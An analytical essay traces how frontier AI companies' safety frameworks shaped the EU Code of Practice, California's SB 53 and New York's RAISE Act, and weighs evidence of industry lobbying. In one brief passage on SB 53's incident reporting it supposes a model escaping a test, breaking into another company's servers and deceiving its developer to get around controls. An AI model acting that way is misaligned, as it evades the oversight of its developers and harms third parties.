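Much of what the AI Office can now demand of frontier developers began as company policy. In 2023 a few developers started to write frontier safety frameworks, and by 2026 the EU, California and New York had built versions of them into their rules. Companies can influence law this way without lobbying, because a lawmaker who starts from a developer's document may adopt its assumptions.

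### The voluntary texts of 2023 and 2024

AI developers made their first joint promises in July 2023, when the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments it had negotiated with seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Among other things, the companies agreed to share information about risks, guard unreleased weights against theft, publish their models' limitations, and have outsiders help test the models. But the commitments did not mention safety frameworks or set a level of danger at which a company would have to hold a model back.

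Anthropic wrote such a rule for itself that September. Its Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of "if-then" promises (Anthropic, 2026). If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, the company would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, and would pause training if they weren't ready. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI's early rule let it keep developing a model only if the risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, which ruled out the top level, "critical" (OpenAI, 2025).

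OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the evaluation organisation METR with proposing company safety policies.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments published a set of promises on behalf of sixteen companies. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the White House commitments almost item by item in one paragraph and otherwise follows the company frameworks. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable" and to explain how it would stay below them. In the extreme, it would "not develop or deploy" the model at all.

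Seoul added a deadline for companies to publish their frameworks, the Paris summit of February 2025. It also brought in developers from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada. But a company could change its approach later if it gave public reasons, and it had to explain only "how, if at all" outsiders took part. There was already reason to doubt such promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed to let the British government test models before release had not yet given it access.

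### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves the methods open. The European Commission appointed independent experts to set these out in the Code, 13 in all according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The nine who led the safety chapter included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who had earlier forecast with Siegmann how far the AI Act would spread. They revised the chapter over nine months in response to comments from developers, civil society and other experts, so companies could press for changes but did not write the text.

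*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the core of the company frameworks. A developer that signs it still writes its own framework, divides risks into tiers and describes the safeguards it will need at each tier.

The experts also added a good deal:

- The developer must cover four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
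- It must estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.
- It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, and of every update, within five business days.
- At least once a year, it checks whether it has kept to the framework and records any lapses and the reasons for them.

The Code also keeps a version of the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, a signatory must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead with it. The developer chooses the criteria for this decision but must justify them, and its framework must be "state-of-the-art". The "state-of-the-art" requirement can become stricter without anyone rewriting the Code, because a method that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027.

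### California and New York

In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier AI and asked a group of academics and industry experts for recommendations. State senator Scott Wiener then wrote a less strict bill, SB 53, to carry out those recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch".

In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice, but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. The law therefore requires every large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, and most of them, such as capability thresholds and the security of model weights, were already common in company policies.

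The legislature added duties that a company policy could not create. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report a serious danger. But SB 53 does not require developers to hold back a model whose risks are too high. They only have to describe how they decide whether to hold back a model, and follow that description.

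Late amendments weakened the bill. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

New York's law changed even more. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

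The amended law, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, no longer contains the ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that it closely follows California's law. This is de jure spillover between two American states. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the amendments also added a $500 million revenue threshold and lowered penalties. But New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days, and will also let its financial regulator write further rules.

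### Four texts compared

The table sets version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) beside the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and SB 53.

| | Anthropic's policy | Seoul commitments | EU Code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk thresholds** | Set by the company for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, and automated research | Set by the company, with government input "as appropriate" | Set and justified by the company, which must cover four named risks | Set by the company for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
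| **Outside testing** | Outside review of a risk report, compulsory only if the model is extremely capable and the public version omits important facts | Company considers outside results "as appropriate" | Independent evaluators test the model, unless it is as safe as an earlier one or the company cannot find qualified evaluators | Company describes how it uses outsiders; no minimum |
| **Incident reporting** | No duty to tell a government | None | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | To the state within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
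| **Penalties** | None | None | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation, including breaches of the company's own framework |

In every column of the table, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. Lawmakers have added penalties and a duty to report incidents, but they have not decided how dangerous a model may be.

### Whose rule is it?

In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Green distinguishes two ways private actors come to make rules. Under delegated authority, states give them the job and can take it back. For example, governments let private auditors check whether projects under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism cut emissions. Under entrepreneurial authority, private actors write rules without a mandate and persuade others to adopt them. An environmental research institute and a business association wrote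 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol this way, and companies around the world now use it to count their emissions.

Frontier safety frameworks began as entrepreneurial authority. No law required Anthropic to write one in 2023, and the company hoped from the start that rivals would copy its policy and that the policy might inform legislation. Anthropic now counts the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as successes for that plan. It has a reason to overstate its influence, but Williams and Freund also call the frameworks a foundation for all three in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI. They count 11 other companies that have adopted such a framework. Green expects private actors to take the lead when powerful states disagree, and the EU and the US government have disagreed about AI regulation for most of this period.

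Entrepreneurial authority describes the later steps less well. The Commission delegated the drafting of the Code to independent experts rather than the companies. California's legislature delegated more to the companies, because SB 53 requires each developer to write the rule that the state then enforces against it. Even the beginning was not wholly private, since developers wrote their first frameworks soon after the White House asked them for promises and while the EU was negotiating the AI Act.

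### Who signed the Code, and how OpenAI mapped its practices to it

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories of the full text, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies that don't need the safety chapter. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

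Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach", as TechInformed reported. The AI Act still binds all these companies if they offer general-purpose models in the EU.

xAI accepted only the safety chapter of the Code, even though that chapter contains the heaviest duties. This suggests that xAI, which already had some kind of safety policy, found those duties fairly easy to accept, and that the copyright and transparency rules were the greater obstacle.

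OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document serves as both the framework required by SB 53 and the public summary of the framework required by the EU Code. It defines severe harm with California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion and sorts risks into the EU's four categories. This fits well with Siegmann and Anderljung's argument about internal procedures, since a developer saves effort by running one process for both jurisdictions.

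On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its powers, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which described how its work matched the Code. The post cited OpenAI's pre-release tests, its published reports on new models, its network of outside testers and the Preparedness Framework. Nearly all of these existed before the Code, so the post is good evidence that OpenAI could fit the Code to what it already did, but weak evidence that the Code made it do anything new.

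### Does the law demand more than companies already did?

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how closely the EU Code follows existing industry practice. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for precedents for the safety measures in the Code's third draft. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

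Both claims can be right, because Stelling and colleagues looked for precedents one measure at a time and did not test whether any company complied. If one company uses outside testers, another forecasts its models' abilities and a third reports incidents, each measure has a precedent, but a rule requiring all three would still make every company do more.

Harmful manipulation is a clear example of the Code going beyond existing company policies. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion until the company removed the topic in April 2025. The Code included it three months later, and OpenAI's new framework covers it again. However, the company calls its approach "exploratory", defines no tiers for the risk, and prefers to look for misuse after release. OpenAI has addressed the risk in writing because of the Code, but the AI Office decides whether that is enough.

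SB 53 changes the consequences of breaking a safety policy more than it changes what companies do. A developer that ignored its own policy in 2024 risked embarrassment, but in 2026 California's attorney general can sue a developer that ignores its framework. The $1 million at stake is small for a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, which takes in that much in less than an hour. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $300 million.

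California's reporting duty is also narrow enough that a serious warning could fall outside it. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, but nobody is hurt. The developer might still have to report the escape, but only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls and the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

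Making a company's own promises enforceable also gives it a reason to promise less. In its framework, OpenAI says it "may" seek advice from outside experts, wording that would be very hard to breach. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now keep two documents, one for regulators and a voluntary one for practices that may go beyond the law. This lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one. The state can directly enforce only the framework written for the law, but the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers what a developer writes elsewhere.

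### What a company can still change alone

Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured developers' commitments could not be "abandoned quietly". Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, the company removed the best-known commitment in its policy.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped this requirement. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. It also wrote that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible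 for one company to build alone.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards but moved protection against theft by the most capable governments to its recommendations for the industry. It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its competitors with such models can show that theirs are safe. It also promises to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months.

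Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the change at first, then became more positive. They pointed out that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed, since a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without such safeguards. They thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would probably not honour. But they also expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they feared other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

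Anthropic could make the change without outside approval. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. The change is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul to hold back a model whose risks it could not control. But the Seoul text allowed companies to revise their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic gave its reasons.

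SB 53 did not prevent this either, because Anthropic complies with it through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, the law would have let Anthropic drop it openly. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need any official's approval. The law can therefore stop a company from breaking a promise only while the promise remains in its framework.

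The EU Code leaves Anthropic less freedom. As a signatory, it must still hold back a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable by its own criteria, whatever its rivals do. It could loosen the criteria, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office and defend the new criteria as state of the art. If the AI Office disagreed, it could use its powers under the Act. Anthropic could also withdraw from the Code, but the Act would still require it to reduce systemic risks.

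Anthropic soon replaced version 3.0 of the policy. It lists three newer versions, which took effect on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026.

### A floor or a ceiling

Supporters of these laws point out that developers can no longer drop the required practices under commercial pressure, and that the laws also bind developers that never adopted them voluntarily. Sceptics worry that a legislature that writes existing practice into law may conclude that it has dealt with the problem, and that companies can then treat the legal minimum as all that anyone expects of them.

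The American states show most clearly how company safety policies have become a ceiling on what the law requires. In SB 53, California's legislators adopted the industry's approach to managing risk without setting a minimum level of safety. New York's legislators tried to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, then settled for nearly the same text as California's. SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic has proposed a federal transparency law with much the same content, and if Congress adopted one and preempted state law, no state could require more.

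However, developers have still gone beyond these laws and asked for stricter ones. Anthropic's public risk reports include an overall judgement of risk that SB 53 does not require it to publish. Four months after dropping its pledge, the company was asking for compulsory tests and an agency that could block a release. Its reasoning in February supports such a law, because a pause that would do too much damage to one company acting alone would do much less if every competitor had to pause too.

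Once the RAISE Act applies in January 2027, New York's regulator can raise the minimum requirements without a new statute. The EU Code has a similar mechanism because it requires frameworks to be state-of-the-art, which it defines as going beyond best practice. If leading developers all weakened their policies, as Williams and Freund feared, the legal standard should therefore not fall with them. But the AI Office would have to show that a better method existed, and developers hold much of the knowledge it would need to do that.

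## Whether lobbying changed the laws of the EU and the United States

Developers influence laws through the safety policies they publish, and also by asking legislators directly for changes. One way to judge whether the requests work is to compare each one with the legislative text before and after it, and check whether anyone else wanted the same change.

The evidence of influence is strong if officials say, or records show, that they changed a text because of a company. It is moderate if a company is documented asking for a change that officials later made but also had other reasons to make. It is weak if the only evidence is that a company liked the result. Even strong evidence of influence does not establish regulatory capture, because the change may have served the public.

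### OpenAI's requests on the AI Act

In 2022 European legislators were considering whether to classify general-purpose AI systems as "high risk", which would have brought duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper about this in September. The paper became public the next June, when Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published it in TIME magazine with Commission records of the company's meetings. By then the European Parliament had approved its version of the Act, so it is possible to compare three of the requests with that text:

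- OpenAI asked legislators not to treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. The Parliament's text did not.
- It asked them to drop an amendment that would have made a system high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. The amendment did not appear in the Parliament's text.
- It wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description. Legislators later added an exemption that, according to Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

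This is moderate evidence of influence. The requests are dated and came before the changes, but Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the companies that build general-purpose systems. Legislators had a good reason of their own to drop the amendment, since it would have covered even a chatbot that drafts a birthday invitation, because the text could pass for human work. No official credits OpenAI with a change in the records Perrigo describes. OpenAI said it wrote the paper because policymakers had asked for its views.

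Whether OpenAI won also depends on the point of comparison. The Parliament's text was less strict than the 2022 amendments but stricter than the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament added a separate set of duties for "foundation models", including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the separate category.

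### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and two governments

The Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the member states, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they proposed that the Act regulate uses of AI and that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

This was close to what two European developers wanted. Arthur Mensch of Mistral had argued publicly that the Act should regulate products, not models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to the company and a shareholder. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, made a similar case to the German government.

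The deal of December 2023 gave the three governments only part of what they wanted. It imposed binding duties, backed by fines, on every provider of a general-purpose model. But the heaviest duties applied only above a computing threshold that Mistral's published models did not reach at the time, and open-source models, which Mistral was then releasing, were exempt from some of the paperwork. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the result as a severe weakening, because negotiators left important safeguards to a voluntary Code of Practice. That description is fair when the deal is compared with the Parliament's text, but the deal was stricter than what the joint paper had proposed.

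There is strong evidence that the governments changed the law, since they put their demand in writing and the Parliament had to compromise with them. There is moderate evidence that the companies changed the governments' minds. Mistral had unusually good access through its adviser, but France and Germany already wanted successful AI companies of their own and might have taken the same position without lobbying. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the Parliament asked whether an American company had gained from a campaign to protect European ones.

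### Who had access to the drafting of the Code

The Code of Practice gave companies another chance to influence the rules. Nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting, which lasted from September 2024 to July 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl investigated the process using leaked lobbying papers and interviews with participants.

They found that developers attended dedicated workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitations. Other organisations mostly took part in large online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance, and officials normally considered the ten with the most votes. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled officials telling them to expect only minor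 changes from then on.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied this account, saying that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with separate workshops for developers. A better defence is that developers would have to follow the Code, so the experts needed to know what was practical. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain also pointed out that the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society, and he thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive, although they found it too fast and too technical for many groups to follow.

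Developers had better access than anyone else, but the drafts are better evidence of whether they used it successfully. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that developers had to assess. In confidential papers to member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that assessing this risk should be optional. The third draft made it optional, and the final Code did not restore it to the compulsory list. The companies also objected to checking the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. The third draft replaced the earlier requirement for "due diligence" with the weaker "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

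These changes are the closest match between request and result in any of the European cases, but the evidence is still moderate because nobody has published a record of why the experts made them. American pressure could explain them instead. The US government sent the Commission a letter against the Code, but news of it emerged only in late April 2025, after the third draft had appeared in March. But Vice President Vance had attacked European AI rules in February, so the experts were already working in a hostile climate. Fortune (2025) reported in March that legislators who had helped write the AI Act blamed both company lobbying and the Trump administration. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes a letter in which members of the Parliament accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law.

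Because the Code is voluntary, companies could also bargain by refusing to sign it, which they cannot do with ordinary laws. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign the second draft without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. The Code would have been of little use if no large developer had signed it, so the drafters had a reason to make concessions even if the companies' arguments did not persuade them.

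Whether lobbying weakened the Code in the final months of drafting remains disputed. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission was giving a few American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. EU officials rejected claims that industry pressure had weakened the Code, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version served Europe's economic goals better than the first had. But companies did not get everything they wanted. The final Code still requires outside evaluation in most cases, despite their objections, and Meta refused to sign even after the changes.

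Campaigners also complained about the consultants who helped the Commission organise the drafting of the Code. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners were taking their complaint to the EU Ombudsman. The lead firm, Wavestone, won a partnership award from Microsoft while working on the Code. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, which would have given them a chance to favour their clients, though there is no evidence that they did.

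### The Digital Omnibus

By July 2025, technology companies and the businesses that use their products were pressing the Commission to delay the AI Act itself. The Commission refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later, it proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

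Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposal with papers from companies and trade associations. Three of those associations, CCIA, DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, represent large American technology companies, among others. The table also shows what the Parliament and the member states finally agreed.

| Subject | What industry requested | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
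|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | Delay until at least 12 months after standards or guidance are ready (CCIA, DigitalEurope) | Delay of up to 16 months for stand-alone systems | Delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems, with a fixed date |
| Public register of AI systems | Abolish it (DigitalEurope), or leave out systems that their makers judge not to be high risk (Dot Europe) | Leave those systems out | Makers must still register those systems |
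| Using sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allow it for all AI systems and models (Google) | Allow it more widely | Allow it more widely, but only if strictly necessary |
| Enforcement | Pause the whole Act (Meta) | No general pause | No general pause, and more powers for the AI Office |

The Commission's proposal closely matches what industry asked for, but the final law is less favourable to industry. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* reports that the negotiators restored the duty to register and the stricter test for sensitive data. They also banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without consent, and cut the extra time companies would get to label AI-generated content from six months to three, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Industry therefore seems to have had more success with the Commission than with the Parliament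 and the national governments.

Lobbying was one of several reasons for the delay. Standards that companies needed for compliance were late, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists as one cause. EU leaders had also wanted simpler rules since 2024, when reports by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta warned that Europe was losing ground economically. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The US government also wanted weaker rules.

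The evidence that lobbying influenced the delay is therefore moderate. It is somewhat stronger for the proposal on the register, because late standards don't explain why a company should stop telling the public that it considers its own system exempt. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* reports that the Centre invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond to the accusations about the Omnibus, and that none did.

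### California's vetoed bill and its successor

The clearest evidence that a developer changed an AI bill comes from California. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers for causing a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed safety rules beforehand. In August Wiener removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred, and dropped a planned state agency for frontier models. Wiener, who wrote the bill, said publicly that the amendments addressed Anthropic's main concerns, which is strong evidence that the company's lobbying changed it. Anthropic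 then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

The veto on 29 September is harder to explain. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate these risks instead. Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power and ignored how people used them, so it could miss dangerous smaller models. He had also said that it might have a chilling effect on the state's AI industry, a common argument among the companies. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill too, while the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The evidence that companies caused the veto is moderate, because they had asked for it but so had senior members of the governor's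 own party.

The veto affected the next bill, SB 53, more than any later lobbying did. Wiener knew that Newsom could veto it too, so he followed the advice of the governor's experts and left out the general duty to prevent catastrophes. Industry still won changes in September 2025, when legislators lowered the maximum penalty and removed a requirement, included in a July version, for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, while trade associations continued to oppose it.

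In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code or agreed to federal testing. The final law, SB 53, contains a much narrower version, which lets developers report safety incidents under a federal scheme instead of California's if the state decides that the two are equivalent. The evidence that lobbying influenced SB 53 is moderate, because the changes suited the industry but also made it easier for legislators to get the governor's signature.

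### New York's governor and the RAISE Act

Industry groups lobbied against New York's RAISE Act between its passage in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul's decision on the bill in December. They argued that separate state rules would burden developers. New York's governors often sign a bill only if legislators promise to amend it, and Hochul used this practice to replace most of the text with a close copy of California's law.

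The amended law no longer bans unreasonably dangerous releases, but it is still stricter than California's in places, so the industry did not dictate it. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

Hochul had other reasons to prefer California's text. California's governor had already approved it, and President Trump had threatened states with lawsuits over AI laws about a week before she signed. The evidence that lobbying caused the change is moderate at best. Records of what the companies told her office between June and December would help settle the question.

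The campaign also became a warning to other legislators. In November 2025 an industry-funded group called Leading the Future chose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. The group attacked him too late to affect the legislature's vote, but legislators in other states could conclude that sponsoring a similar bill would make them targets too. That effect would be very difficult to measure, because it would consist of bills that were never introduced.

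### The fight over preemption

A federal law could override the AI laws of California, New York and every other state at once. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal rules that would preempt state ones, and Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted a single national approach. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill.

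The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors had objected to losing power over their own states, and attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep their consumer and child protection laws. Amodei had also argued publicly against the ban, calling it too blunt. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach preemption to a defence bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and told other departments to look for federal money they could withhold from states with laws they considered too burdensome. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, but it makes passing one riskier for states.

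The companies had asked for preemption and the president agreed, which is moderate evidence that they influenced the order. But his AI adviser at the time, David Sacks, was a technology investor who opposed most state regulation, so it is hard to separate the industry's influence from the administration's own views. Lobbying clearly failed in Congress.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic's own position on state laws came into question in October 2026, when Politico obtained a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological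 weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft left out the fourth danger on Amodei's list from June, AI that automates AI research.

Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

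Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. That argument has some support from the events of June, when the Commerce Department used a letter to take Fable 5 away from foreign users. Anthropic's bill would have required the government to persuade a court. But the department acted under export law, and a new safety law would not necessarily have removed that power.

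Anthropic gave two explanations for the bill. A spokesperson said that it represented the proposals the company had advocated since June. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had asked what those proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino and replies that a company's first draft matters because legislators may treat it as the starting point for negotiation. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

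*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Outside checks | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Only for an imminent catastrophe, and through a court | Private evaluators, whom developers may pay | Some would lose effect |
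| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government could block dangerous models | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Advanced models would need approval before release | Evaluations before approval | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government could block models and require limits on how fast abilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies | Stay in force |

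There is little sign so far that Anthropic's draft has shaped these proposals. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, and the MONITOR Act would require the developer to wait for approval instead of requiring the government to prove a danger. The SAFE AI Act resembles some of Amodei's other suggestions, such as placing evaluators inside companies and limiting the pace of progress. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because bank supervision was an obvious model for the first idea and many people outside Anthropic had called for the second. None of the proposals is law, and companies will have more chances to change them.

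### What the companies spent

Meta spends far more on lobbying than OpenAI or Anthropic, but the two smaller companies are increasing their spending quickly. The 2025 figures below come from federal disclosures. The figures for the first half of 2026 combine the second-quarter amounts reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) with first-quarter amounts calculated from the percentage changes reported there.

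| Organisation | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Election spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $26 million | About $13 million | $65 million planned for state elections, as of February 2026 |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | About $2.2 million | Its president, Greg Brockman, gave personally to Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | About $3 million | About $3.5 million | $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 |
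| Leading the Future | Not a lobbying group | Not a lobbying group | Said it had raised $125 million in 2025, largely from Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman |

Spending rose again in the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the American watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in total, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's totals are not comparable with those in the table, possibly because POGO also counts payments to outside lobbying firms. For the second quarter, POGO reports about $6.1 million for the three companies, while Stan's figures add up to $4.4 million.

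Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimate that the whole digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers lobbying on issues from online advertising to data protection, so it is a poor measure of what AI companies alone spend.

These sums show how hard companies are trying, but they are a poor guide to what they achieve. Companies spend more when they feel threatened, so spending can rise because regulation is becoming more likely. POGO links the 2026 increase to growing criticism of AI from both parties. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, and the Senate still rejected the ban on state AI laws almost unanimously.

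The totals also combine spending on unrelated subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress they had lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and defence contracts as well as cybersecurity, and they don't have to say how much they spent on each. Some of the most effective lobbying costs very little. For example, Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 led to more documented changes in a bill than any of the campaign money did.

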